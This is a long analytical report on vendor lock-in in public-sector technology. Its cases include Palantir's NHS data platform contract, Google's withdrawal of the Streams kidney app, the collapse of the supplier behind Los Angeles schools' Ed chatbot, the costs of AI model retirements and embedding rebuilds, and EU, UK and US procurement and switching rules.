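Owning an application is less useful if it runs only on someone else's software. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the Federated Data Platform to a bank vault that provides tools for building things inside it. An NHS team that moved to another platform would know how it had built its applications, but would lose some of the tools it had used. The NHS may therefore own a theatre-scheduling application built on Foundry and still have to rewrite it to use it elsewhere.

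It is also hard to tell what the NHS owns. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, co-founder of the Open Data Institute, told the MPs that NHS experts had supplied much of the knowledge in the data model, while Palantir's engineers had mapped it into their own format. He advised getting a warranty that the model contained none of the supplier's intellectual property. Martin Wrigley, an MP who has studied the contract, said its clause on "know-how" gave all such know-how to Palantir. Gill and her officials maintained that the data model and the NHS-built tools were transferable.

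The contract has an exit management schedule with terms for moving data and services to another supplier or back to the NHS. Users can export data at any time, and the NHS can take control of the service in an emergency. *One end date is not an exit* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), from a blog critical of Palantir, repeats Foxglove's claim that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after termination. These exit terms are much better than any made public for the one-dollar chatbots. They reduce the contractual cost of leaving, but someone still has to do the technical work.

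Staff skills may be the hardest thing to replace. NHS England says its own employees build and maintain many of the national products. But the government has been cutting staff at NHS England and the regional boards, and Ayub Bhayat, the official responsible for the FDP, accepted that there would be fewer digital staff. Hennessy thought the failure to develop the workforce had left the NHS too reliant on its suppliers' skills.

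He also agreed that the organisations most at risk of lock-in were those that had little software before the FDP. A trust that replaced spreadsheets with Foundry has gained the most from it and has nothing to go back to, while one that already had good software can use the FDP for one or two tasks and drop it more easily.

### How many trusts use it, and what the benefits are worth

In June 2026 Gill told a committee of MPs that 170 trusts had signed up to the platform and 139 were using it. One committee member put the total number of hospital, community and mental health trusts at 205, which would mean about two-thirds were using it. By the end of March, 117 of the 134 trusts that run general hospitals were using the platform and reporting benefits, against a contractual target of 100.

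These numbers are weaker evidence of demand from hospitals than Rob Thompson, the chief digital officer at the health department and NHS England, suggested. NHS planning guidance in October 2025 told trusts that they "should" adopt the platform, though officials later clarified that trusts with better tools could keep them. The central contract also pays for the platform, so signing up does not show that a trust would choose it over a rival at the same price.

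Ministers have said the FDP could deliver up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time. Gill credited it with helping 100,000 patients have procedures, and Bhayat said 94,000 patients had benefited from its cancer tool. Most published measures compare activity or waiting lists before and after a trust adopted the platform, or count its users. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think-tank, said nobody could be sure of the benefits without estimating what would have happened anyway.

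A shorter waiting list does not necessarily mean that patients are treated sooner. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 people on its list and the software finds 1,500 who have died, been treated elsewhere or no longer need treatment. Removing them shortens the list by 15% and makes it more accurate, but the other 8,500 people may not be seen any sooner. Hennessy called such entries "ghost patients" and noted that hospitals can remove them without the FDP.

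Measured progress also depends on the starting date. According to Wrigley, Chelsea and Westminster, which tested the platform early, measured its progress against the period just after the pandemic, when hospitals were still recovering. The BMJ's *Palantir* reports the journal's own investigation of the pilot data. At the hearing, MPs disagreed about what a Financial Times figure of 84% meant. Andrew George took it to be the fall in Chelsea and Westminster's outpatient waiting list, while Ben Coleman took it to be the trust's share of the benefits nationwide.

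Foxglove found that a third of trusts using the FDP's tools were doing fewer operations than before. Like the official comparisons, this one does not rule out other causes, such as strikes, staff shortages or a closed ward, but it undermines any claim that the platform reliably increases activity. NHS England has since said it cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect (Health Tech World, *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, 2026).

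A team led by Imperial College London, hired by NHS England in early 2026, has begun a proper evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029. The government's project watchdog rated the FDP "Green" in 2025, which means that the programme is on track, not that patients are better off.

### The break point of 2027

The contract's first three years end in early 2027, a point usually called its break clause. Coleman argued that the contract had no break clause, because it would end unless the government chose to extend it. Bhayat said that NHS England had to give Palantir 90 days' notice if it was not extending. If he is right, doing nothing would favour Palantir. Either way, ministers had to decide by December 2026.

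Two parliamentary committees wanted the English health service to leave its contract with Palantir. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) described the government as "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, the committee wanted an in-house or British replacement and a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. In July the health committee also recommended leaving, citing disputed benefits, available alternatives and public mistrust of a company that works for the US immigration service and the Israeli military.

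Mistrust could lead patients to refuse to share their data, which would make the platform less useful to everyone. One MP cited a Guardian report that officials had warned the previous health secretary that Palantir's public profile would probably make the FDP harder to expand. In October the National Data Guardian, the official adviser on the use of health data, wrote to the minister about patients' trust in the platform.

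The government's case for staying with Palantir was mainly about continuity. Thompson said that the platform "works incredibly well" and that replacing such a system takes one to three years, depending on its size and complexity. During the move, the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform so that the new one could catch up. "The benefits will stop as we exit", he said, though the existing tools could presumably keep running in the meantime. Bhayat added that the previous procurement had taken over 15 months. Gill argued that the NHS could not choose suppliers by political preference, but agreed that it should never depend on a single one.

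Both sides cited Greater Manchester, whose regional board has its own data system. Hennessy said it could match anything the FDP offered such a board, and it includes family doctors' records, which the FDP lacks. But he also told the MPs that running a hospital is a distinctly different job, and Greater Manchester's hospitals do use the FDP. Computer Weekly's *MPs heard Manchester is better than FDP. It seems they were misled*, an opinion article, points out that the system runs on American software from Microsoft, Tableau and Snowflake. Greater Manchester is good evidence that a region can do its planning without Palantir, but not that a British replacement for hospitals was ready.

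The government does not appear to have published an estimate of what leaving Palantir would cost. When an MP asked whether officials had assessed the disruption and expense of moving data away from the company, the government acknowledged in a reply published by UK Parliament (2026) that another supplier could in principle provide the same functions, but it gave no cost or timetable. Without an estimate, nobody outside government can compare the cost of moving in 2027 with the cost of moving later.

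According to a Financial Times report summarised in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), an official review concluded in the autumn that switching within four months would be too disruptive. This was surely correct, but only four months remained because the review came so late. MPs had warned Bhayat in June that a December decision would leave no time for a new procurement.

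On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith announced that the contract would continue until March 2029 and then end. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The next tender will emphasise open standards and leave more room for British technology, though foreign companies may bid. Frith did not say whether Palantir could.

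Palantir called the extension "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain. Hegarty says Palantir's chief lobbyist had told MPs how the company would use the two years to position itself for future contracts.

The new end date looks optimistic. The tender is due to start in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months, so it would finish between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029. If Thompson's range of one to three years is about right, and much of the move has to wait until the NHS has chosen a winner, the hospitals cannot all have moved by March 2029. The contract's remaining options, or the support period that Foxglove describes, could cover the gap, but then Palantir would stay longer than Frith announced.

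If Foxglove is right about the 24 months, the government could also have let the contract lapse in March 2027 and still had Palantir's help until March 2029, the same date as under the extension. Palantir would have spent those two years helping the NHS to leave. Under the extension, it can keep adding hospitals and tools, each of which makes leaving more work. The government may have judged that hospitals would lose too much if development stopped, and it is hard to say it was wrong without better evidence of the benefits.

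### Did lock-in raise the price?

Coleman told the hearing that Palantir "lowballed" to win its public contracts and was then "locked in". The £1 deal fits the first claim, since a company would probably not work for £1 unless it hoped for something later. The second claim is harder to show, because by 2023 the NHS was buying something much larger. The Data Store mainly served national officials during an emergency, whereas the FDP contract funds the platform for up to 240 organisations. At £47 million a year, that is about £196,000 for each organisation.

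The FDP's prices do not start low and rise later either. If the £182.2 million in the award notice and the £330 million total cover the same work, the first three years cost about £61 million each and the four optional years about £37 million each. High setup costs would explain the drop. At that rate, the two-year extension costs about £74 million. Palantir had to offer its terms while it still had competitors.

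The two extensions in 2023 look more like hold-up. The yearly rate roughly doubled, from £12 million to £23 million, when the old contract had run out, no replacement existed and no rival could bid. But the NHS was also using the system for more than Covid by then, so the increase may reflect extra work. Without a breakdown of what each payment bought, it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart.

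Lock-in has more clearly affected how long the NHS stays with Palantir than how much it pays. The government wants to avoid over-dependence and plans to replace the contract, but says it could not leave in 2027 without too much disruption. This is stronger evidence of lock-in than an ordinary renewal would be.

If Palantir is allowed to bid in 2027, the NHS will have to decide, as GSA did with mainframes, whether to add switching costs to each rival's bid. That choice could determine the outcome, because at least 139 trusts would have to move if a rival won.

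## Services ended by the supplier: a hospital app, a school chatbot and retired models

Palantir wants to stay in the NHS while the government tries to arrange its departure, but Google withdrew an app that doctors and nurses at some London hospitals were using. A supplier can also run out of money, as the maker of a chatbot for Los Angeles schools did less than three months after the launch. Much more often, an AI company shuts down an old model and tells its customers to move to a newer one. The buyer then has to pay for the switch and complete it by the company's deadline.

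### Streams, the kidney app

Streams was a phone app that DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, built with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust. It was first built to catch acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill patients if nobody spots it in their blood tests. The app alerted specialists to worrying results and let them look up the patient's other results without finding a computer. It did not use AI, and the alerts came from a standard NHS formula. This surprised people enough that DeepMind published an explanation, *Why doesn't Streams use AI?*

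The two organisations began a five-year partnership in November 2016, according to Royal Free London. A few months later DeepMind (2017) reported that some nurses thought the app was saving them up to two hours a day. This was early feedback passed on by the supplier, and there was no comparison group.

Researchers from University College London and DeepMind published an evaluation of Streams in 2019. The hospital missed 12.4% of emergency kidney cases before Streams and 3.3% afterwards, and the average cost of an admission fell by 17%, or about £2,000, before counting the cost of the app. But they found no clear improvement in the main outcome, the recovery of patients' kidneys. Streams seems to have made care faster and perhaps cheaper, but there is no strong evidence that it made patients healthier.

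DeepMind announced in November 2018 that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, and the Royal Free signed new agreements with Google Health in September 2019. Imperial College Healthcare, another London trust, had started using the app in January 2019 and also transferred its agreement. Both trusts had chosen a specialist company that was working closely with their clinicians, but they ended up depending on the plans of a much larger company, for which Streams was a small product.

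In July 2021 Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust added two sentences to an old announcement, *Trust updates technology partnership to continue improvements to patient care*. Google Health had told the trust that it planned to decommission Streams, so the trust would stop using the app at the end of the month. The update did not give the date of the warning or name a replacement. Patients' results were still in the hospital's own systems, so staff could presumably look them up on a computer again, but they lost the convenience for which the trust had bought Streams.

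Olsen reports in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that nearly all the NHS trusts using the app had stopped before Google's decision became public. At least one of them, Imperial, stopped because Google had told it that the app was going to end, so its departure did not prompt the decision. Google also said that its decision to end Streams came before it broke up its health division that summer.

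The Royal Free was the exception. Google said the trust would keep using Streams "for the near future", and Telecare Aware's *Another Google termination* noted that it was the only trust whose contract had not expired and that nobody had published an end date. The contract seems to have let the Royal Free keep the app longer, but it could not give Google a reason to keep improving an app with one customer, and its original five-year term was due to end that November.

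Streams is a mild case because the app mainly displayed information that the hospitals already held. If it had been the only place where staff recorded kidney patients' treatment, Imperial could not have left so quickly. The benefit that the evaluation measured would probably be harder to replace. A trust that relied on the alerts would need another way to make sure a specialist sees urgent results, and would have to teach staff to use it.

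### "Ed", the Los Angeles chatbot

The Los Angeles Unified School District is the second-largest in the United States. In June 2023 its board approved a contract of up to $6.2 million over five years with AllHere, a small company in Boston, for a chatbot called Ed. The district said it was dealing with chronic absence, falling results and disengaged pupils after the pandemic, and wanted the most advanced technology available. Ed was to answer questions from pupils and parents about grades and tests, remind them about school, and direct each pupil to suitable lessons.

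Superintendent Alberto Carvalho launched the Los Angeles school district's chatbot, Ed, on 20 March 2024. On 14 June Ed's supplier, AllHere, put most of its employees on unpaid leave, and the district turned off the chatbot the same day, 86 days after the launch. A district official said in the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (2024) that nobody at the district had suspected a problem until then.

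AllHere's chief technology officer wrote that he had stayed on with a very small team to avoid interrupting Ed and to help with an orderly transition. The district switched the chatbot off anyway, which was probably sensible. The software could have kept running for months, but AllHere had also supplied the human moderators who oversaw it, and with almost no staff the company could hardly have kept the service safe for children.

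Ed was both a chatbot and a web portal, and the portal survived. Pupils could still use a single login to find their records, assignments and other information through menus. The district already held this information, so it mainly lost the chatbot when it lost AllHere. The chatbot had answered only questions it recognised, and might otherwise tell a pupil to ask the teacher.

The district paid AllHere $3 million, about half the contract's value, in roughly the first of the contract's five years. It told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the payments were appropriate for the work done, which may be true, since building a chatbot costs more than running one. But the district was paying early for development that it expected to benefit from later. If a supplier fails in between, the buyer can pay a fair price for the work and still end up with very little.

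Few people seem to have noticed that Ed was gone. Carvalho had said that 55,000 pupils in 101 schools would get the chatbot immediately. According to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026), the district later described the trial as a sample of pupils and parents at a small number of schools. Because few people used Ed, the district lost money but did not become locked in. If the collapse had come three years later, and teachers had been relying on Ed to follow up absences, the district would have had to find a replacement in the middle of a school year.

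The Miami-Dade school district, where Carvalho had been superintendent before he moved to Los Angeles, gave AllHere a $1.89 million contract in October 2022 to send supportive text messages to struggling pupils. Government Technology reports that when AllHere abandoned the work, the district lost contact with more than 3,000 users and scrapped the materials it had prepared. In November 2024 Miami-Dade moved to bar the company from its contracts for three years, which would have little effect because AllHere was bankrupt.

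### What happened to the pupils' data

Chris Whiteley, a senior software engineer whom AllHere laid off in April 2024, told The 74, an education news site, that the chatbot mishandled pupils' records. He said it put personal details into every prompt, even when they were irrelevant, and shared them unnecessarily with other companies. He also said that servers outside the United States processed seven out of eight requests. In The 74's story *Whistleblower*, he said he had warned the district, its inspector general and state officials but got no reply. Investigators from the inspector general's office met him the day after the story appeared.

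EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) reports that the district said it had closely reviewed the platform for compliance with privacy law and that AllHere's contract required the company to comply. Two weeks after Whiteley's account appeared, a spokesperson told LAist that pupils' data would stay protected whatever happened to AllHere, because the company could not store it abroad without permission.

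That does not fully answer Whiteley, who was talking about where the data was processed. A server abroad can process a question without storing it, which might satisfy a rule about storage. The district official in charge of the programme agreed that the conduct Whiteley described would break the contract. The district has published no finding on whether it happened, so the public still doesn't know which other companies received pupils' details or whether they deleted them.

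A contract is also weak protection once the supplier has collapsed. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between halting a harm, correcting it and compensating the people affected. The Los Angeles school district could halt any misuse by turning off its chatbot, Ed. Correcting it would have meant tracing the data through several other firms with the help of engineers who had been sent home. Compensation would have had to come from a company that filed for bankruptcy in September 2024, when its largest creditor was already claiming $630,000.

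### The fraud case and the later investigations

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) alleges that she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in a year when it had earned about $11,000, and that she raised nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty. Keierleber and Moore found in March 2026 that the court file had shown no activity since September 2025.

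Prosecutors allege that she defrauded investors, and have not accused her of defrauding the school district. The allegations still matter to public buyers, who often treat a supplier's investors as evidence that it is sound. If the prosecutors are right, AllHere's investors had themselves been misled, and asking the company for its accounts might not have helped the district either. Calling the customers that AllHere listed would have been a better check, because a false customer list is much harder to keep up than false accounts.

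Carvalho promised a task force of outside experts and expected it to finish in about three months. About 19 months later, according to Keierleber and Moore, nobody had published any findings, and the inspector general's reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere. Keierleber and Moore also obtained a calendar invitation in which Debra Kerr, a consultant for AllHere and a longtime friend of Carvalho, invited senior district staff to a January 2023 meeting about the company. The board voted on the contract five months later. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed, and Carvalho has said that he played no part in choosing AllHere, which won the work through the required bidding.

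On 25 February 2026 FBI agents searched Carvalho's home and office and Kerr's home in Florida. People who had read the warrant confirmed that the search concerned AllHere, according to *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* (Blume, Winton and Mejia, 2026), but federal authorities have not said so publicly. Carvalho denied any wrongdoing and resigned on 21 June. Prosecutors had not charged him as of that week, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

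The school board had been planning to vote on dismissing Carvalho. LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026) reports that the board accused him, among many other things, of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere to speak at a conference, and of attending dinners during the procurement. His lawyers called the letter a "political hit job". They said the district's earlier inquiries into AllHere had cleared him, and that the district had found no evidence he broke federal law in dealing with any vendor.

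These inquiries may establish whether the district chose AllHere properly. They are less useful for deciding how a district should protect itself from a supplier that fails, because an honest start-up can also run out of money three months after a launch. Ed was custom-made, so no other customer had a reason to keep it going. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that schools should test a tool on a small group before rolling it out. A small test would have limited the damage here only if the district had also held back most of the money until the test was over.

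Ed has not returned to pupils. The district intended to bring it back in July 2024, and in November it still hoped to salvage the chatbot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Founder of company that created LAUSD chatbot charged with fraud* (2024). Instead, in September 2026, the district began blocking all generative AI tools on pupils' laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use, in a surprise to school board*). The latest version of the service is therefore the portal without the chatbot.

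### Models with a retirement date

Few public bodies will lose a supplier the way Los Angeles did, but almost every one that uses a proprietary model will go through a model retirement, in which the supplier permanently shuts down a version. The main commercial reason, which Anthropic gave in November 2025, is that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Newer models are also usually better, and most customers move to them without complaint.

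The notice varies a good deal, even within one company.

| Service | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Assistants API | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 12 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 6 months |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 11 weeks |

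GPT-4.5 was a preview, a trial version that suppliers do not promise to keep. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, promised at least 60 days' notice for finished models and 30 for previews, and normally kept a finished model for at least a year after its launch. Google's cloud had a similar timetable, and retired the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro exactly one year after releasing it.

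Anthropic had not committed to keeping Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the FDA employee complained about losing, beyond September 2026. Reviewers who were used to it might have had to give it up that autumn even without President Trump's order, though they would then have had two months to prepare and a successor from the same company.

When a model is retired on Azure, customers can let Microsoft move them automatically to a newer version, or they can decline, in which case the service stops answering on the retirement date. For a benefits office, the automatic upgrade avoids an interruption, but caseworkers may then get different answers from a model that nobody there has checked, which is harder to notice than an interruption. An office that cannot stop paying claimants will probably choose the automatic upgrade, so it should have someone keep track of the date.

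When OpenAI ended the Assistants API, customers had more work to do than when they changed models. An API lets one program use another. This one, introduced in November 2023, let developers build an assistant without storing the conversations themselves, because OpenAI kept them in its own system as "threads". The Responses API, which replaced it, has a different structure, so customers had to rewrite parts of their software. OpenAI provided a migration guide but no automatic tool for moving old threads. It advised customers to start new conversations in the new system and copy the old ones across as necessary.

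A year was reasonable notice, especially for a service that OpenAI had always labelled a beta. But the customers who had saved the most work by letting OpenAI store their conversations had the most to move. A neighbouring office that had kept its conversations in its own database only had to change the connection.

### What has to be tested again

A newer model can be better on average but worse at a particular task. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. The March version correctly identified whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version did so 51% of the time. The share of programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

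Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that this did not show a loss of ability. For example, the June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had counted such answers as failures although the code inside might be fine. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable. But the marks would still have caused a breakdown in an office whose software passes the model's answer straight to another program. Both models were retired long ago, and there is no reason to expect drops of this size from every upgrade, but an office has to test its tasks to find out which have changed.

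If the benefits office learns that its model will shut down in 60 days, its first job is to save the old model's answers to a set of real cases, because after the shutdown it will have nothing else to compare the new model with. The office may also need those answers if a claimant appeals against a decision that the old model helped to draft, since nobody can run a retired model again to see what it would have done.

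The office then runs its 60 standing prompts on the new model and rewrites those that no longer work. At an hour per prompt, as in the earlier standby-model example, this takes 60 hours.

Checking for accuracy and fairness takes longer. Suppose the assistant summarises claims, and the office wants to know whether it makes more mistakes for claimants who write in poor English. If the true error rates were 5% for fluent writers and 10% for the others, the office would need about 430 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical standard. Marking 860 summaries at ten minutes each would take a caseworker about 143 hours. A sample of 50 from each group would be much quicker to mark, but would usually miss a difference of this size.

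The office must also update the documents that allowed it to use the assistant, such as its privacy and security assessments. If these take 40 hours, the whole job looks like this:

| Task | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60 prompts, one hour each | 60 |
| Accuracy and fairness | 860 cases, ten minutes each | 143 |
| Approvals | Updating the assessments | 40 |
| Total | | 243 |

At $50 an hour, the work costs about $12,000, roughly half the office's $24,000 yearly token bill for ordinary use. One person working full-time would need six weeks, which fits into 60 days if the person starts at once and the security team has no backlog. If a model lasts a year and a half, the office has to do this twice every three years, and the supplier's price list doesn't include the expense.

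When a supplier retires a model, it generally retires the fine-tuned versions too, and the office has to train and test a replacement. If the supplier doesn't offer fine-tuning on the new model, the office has to get the same results from prompts alone.

A retirement also makes it slightly easier to leave a supplier. The office has to repeat its tests whichever model it chooses, so testing no longer counts as a cost of moving to a rival. This makes little difference to the benefits office, where testing costs $12,000, or $12 per caseworker, out of a total switching cost of $150 per caseworker. The retirement matters much more to the neighbouring office, which wrote its own chat window and tuned its instructions to one model. Most of its switching cost was in those instructions, which are now obsolete. That office would do well to try several suppliers' models during the notice period instead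 of accepting the recommended successor.

An office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not face a supplier's retirement date, but it has to maintain the model itself.

### Rebuilding a searchable archive

Retiring a model affects search differently. The benefits office might have 10 million stored passages from old decisions, guidance and letters, which caseworkers search by meaning instead of exact words. A model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of perhaps 3,000 numbers that represents what the passage is about. The same model turns a caseworker's question into another list, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to it. A question about "losing my flat" can then find a passage about eviction.

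Training arranges the numbers differently in each model. The 200th number in one model's list has no particular relation to the 200th in another's, so measuring the distance between the two lists is meaningless, even if they are the same length.

When the supplier shuts down the embedding model, the office still has the 10 million lists of numbers in its own database, but it can no longer turn a new question into a list that can be compared with them. From that day, the office cannot search any of the archive by meaning, even though the supplier never held the archive.

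Processing everything again is cheap. If the passages average 300 tokens, the archive contains 3 billion tokens. OpenAI released its larger embedding model in January 2024 at $0.13 per million tokens, and at that price the job costs $390. The office also needs storage for two indexes while it changes over, but this is inexpensive too, because each index takes about 120 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

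The office then has to test the new search. It might take 500 questions that caseworkers have asked and have an experienced colleague judge the first ten passages that the new index returns for each. At five minutes per question, this takes 42 hours and costs about $2,100, more than five times the cost of the computing. If nobody kept the judgements from the last test, the colleague has to judge the old index's results too, which doubles the cost. The office will also have to reset any rule that hides results below a certain similarity score, because a score of 0.8 may indicate a much better match with one model than with another.

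For a much larger archive of 100 million passages, the computing would cost $3,900, more than a single round of testing, because the computing bill grows with the number of passages and the test does not have to. The estimate also assumes that the office has kept the text of every passage in a usable form. If it stored only the embeddings and a link to scanned letters, it would have to extract the text again first, which could easily cost more than everything else.

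OpenAI has covered part of this cost before. In July 2023 it announced that it would shut down its first-generation embedding models in January 2024, and offered to pay for customers to reprocess their text with the replacement. The offer was generous, but it covered only the part of the bill that a supplier can easily see. On the figures above, it would have saved the benefits office $390 and left it to pay the $2,100.

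## Rules and contract terms meant to make leaving easier

OpenAI chose to pay part of its customers' moving costs in 2023. Several governments have since tried to make this kind of help compulsory, through laws binding suppliers and terms that public buyers must put in their contracts. The European and British measures mainly cover cloud computing and apply only partly to AI. The American measures are about AI, but they are new and less strict than they appear.

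### Europe's Data Act and Britain's cloud inquiry

The EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025. It binds suppliers of "data processing services", meaning computing that customers rent over a network, including finished software. Public bodies have the same rights under it as companies.

A customer who wants to leave has to give at most two months' notice. The supplier then has 30 days to help complete the move, either to a rival or to the customer's own machines, and must keep the service running during the move. If the supplier can show that 30 days is technically impossible, it may take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the period. After the move, the customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data. The supplier may charge no more than its own costs for the switch until 12 January 2027, and nothing from that date.

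The Act has no special rules for language models, but it probably covers hosted chatbots. A customer can take away the data it put in and the data the service produced for it, but not the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets. The benefits office could therefore take its conversations and documents, but probably not a fine-tuned model, because that mixes the office's examples with the supplier's trained parameters.

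The ban on switching charges covers egress fees, the fees cloud companies charge for moving data out. Egress fees matter much less for text than for images. At a typical list price of nine cents a gigabyte, moving the office's 120-gigabyte search index would cost about $11. An archive of 2 petabytes, roughly what the University of Hawai‘i kept with Google, would cost $100,000 to move even at a bulk rate of five cents. The Act does not ban penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it cannot reduce the work of retesting prompts or retraining staff.

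The Act seems to have lowered fees before it applied. Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for data transfer in early 2024, and Amazon said its decision followed the direction set by the Act. The fee cuts don't show that more customers have left. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would exempt some older contracts for custom-made services or with smaller suppliers from many of the switching duties.

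Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published its final decision on the same market in July 2025. It found that egress fees discourage customers from switching clouds or using two at once. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms make it more expensive to run some Microsoft server software on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Microsoft's own, which weakens both rivals.

The decision recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for each company, but it did not order any supplier to change its terms. The inquiry covered cloud services, so it is indirectly relevant to AI products. An office whose server software is cheapest on Microsoft's cloud will tend to rent AI models there too, even if better ones are available elsewhere.

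### What the White House budget office asks for

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal agencies should buy AI. It binds the agencies and applies to suppliers only through the terms agencies write into their contracts.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the congressional watchdog GAO, summarises the memorandum. When an agency invites offers, it should include provisions that encourage bidders to offer knowledge transfer, data and model portability, clear licensing terms and transparent prices. The contract should cover vendor lock-in, government data and intellectual property. If the agency decides not to extend the contract, it should work with the supplier to carry out the terms on rights and data.

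These provisions cover the right subjects but leave most of the content to each agency. A contract must address lock-in, but one vague sentence could arguably meet that requirement. "Model portability" is hard to apply to a proprietary model, because the buyer can never take the model to another vendor. For such a model, the term can only mean that the agency can run the same tool on a different model. The request for transparent prices applies only as far as other law and policy allow. The OneGov renewals of 2026, more than a year after the memorandum, had percentage discounts and no public price ceiling.

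### How agencies manage in practice

GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. All of them predate M-25-22, so the audit describes the problems the memorandum was meant to fix but cannot show whether it worked. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they may not be typical.

Some agencies signed contracts without terms they later needed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the data rights when it signed. For another tool, which helps communities write disaster plans, FEMA used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That contract limited the AI terms FEMA could add, and FEMA could not require the supplier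 to test the tool after the award. FEMA had retired both systems by February 2026.

Agencies often trade control over exit terms for a faster purchase. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. Buying through an existing contract is faster, and it is how agencies got their $1 chatbots, but the agency then takes whatever exit terms that contract has.

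A buyer has much more bargaining power before it signs, as the Army's experience shows. One supplier proposed to charge about $300,000 per vehicle per year for software that helps a new infantry combat vehicle find targets. Across the fleet, licences alone would have cost more than $500 million a year. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. This would have been much harder if it had already built the vehicles around that software.

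Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they struggled to understand AI prices and to settle who owns the data. They also reported a shortage of technical experts. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven system for finding targets in images, held a two-day meeting of its legal, programme and contracting staff to work out data rights. Afterwards, they still wanted more training.

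GAO examined AI purchases at four agencies and found that none required staff to record what they had learned. Veterans Affairs dropped a suicide-prevention tool in January 2023 because the improvement it offered did not justify the extra cost. Staff did not record any lessons, although the department has several other AI purchases in the same field. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons, including useful contract clauses. Until they do, each office that leaves a supplier will have to work out the cost for itself.

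Officials told GAO that they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own and that vetted contract terms would help. A standard clause could provide such terms, and GSA had published a draft of one a month before GAO's audit appeared.

### GSA's draft clause and its critics

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* came out on 6 March 2026. It would have bound companies selling AI through GSA's contracts and, through them, the developers of the underlying models. Unlike the European rules, it explicitly mentioned models.

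The draft's exit provisions required suppliers to provide tools for exporting all government data, including conversation histories, uploaded documents and custom knowledge bases, in an open format that other software can read. The export had to preserve the links between records so that another system could rebuild them. The benefits office, for example, would get each conversation together with the claim it concerned, instead of a long file of loose text. The draft also banned proprietary formats and technologies that "create vendor dependencies".

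Under the draft, the government would own its data and any "custom developments", including models fine-tuned for it, while the supplier kept the base model. Owning a fine-tuned model is of limited use because it is normally the base model with some parameters changed, so an agency that owns the changes still cannot run the result without the supplier's permission. The draft also told suppliers to delete custom developments at the end of the contract unless the government directed otherwise in writing. An agency's best protection is to keep its training examples.

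Another provision stopped suppliers using government data to inform their sales, strategy or other business decisions. This matters for lock-in because a supplier can see how many caseworkers open the assistant every morning and how quickly use recovers after a fault. From that, it can estimate what the office would pay to keep the assistant, perhaps better than the office can. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, calls this usage data "data dust" and warns that it can shape a supplier's pricing and future bids.

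Industry objected strongly. The law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that schedule contracts usually include the supplier's standard commercial licence, but the draft did not refer to one. GSA extended the comment deadline and left the clause out of the contract update in which it had planned to include it.

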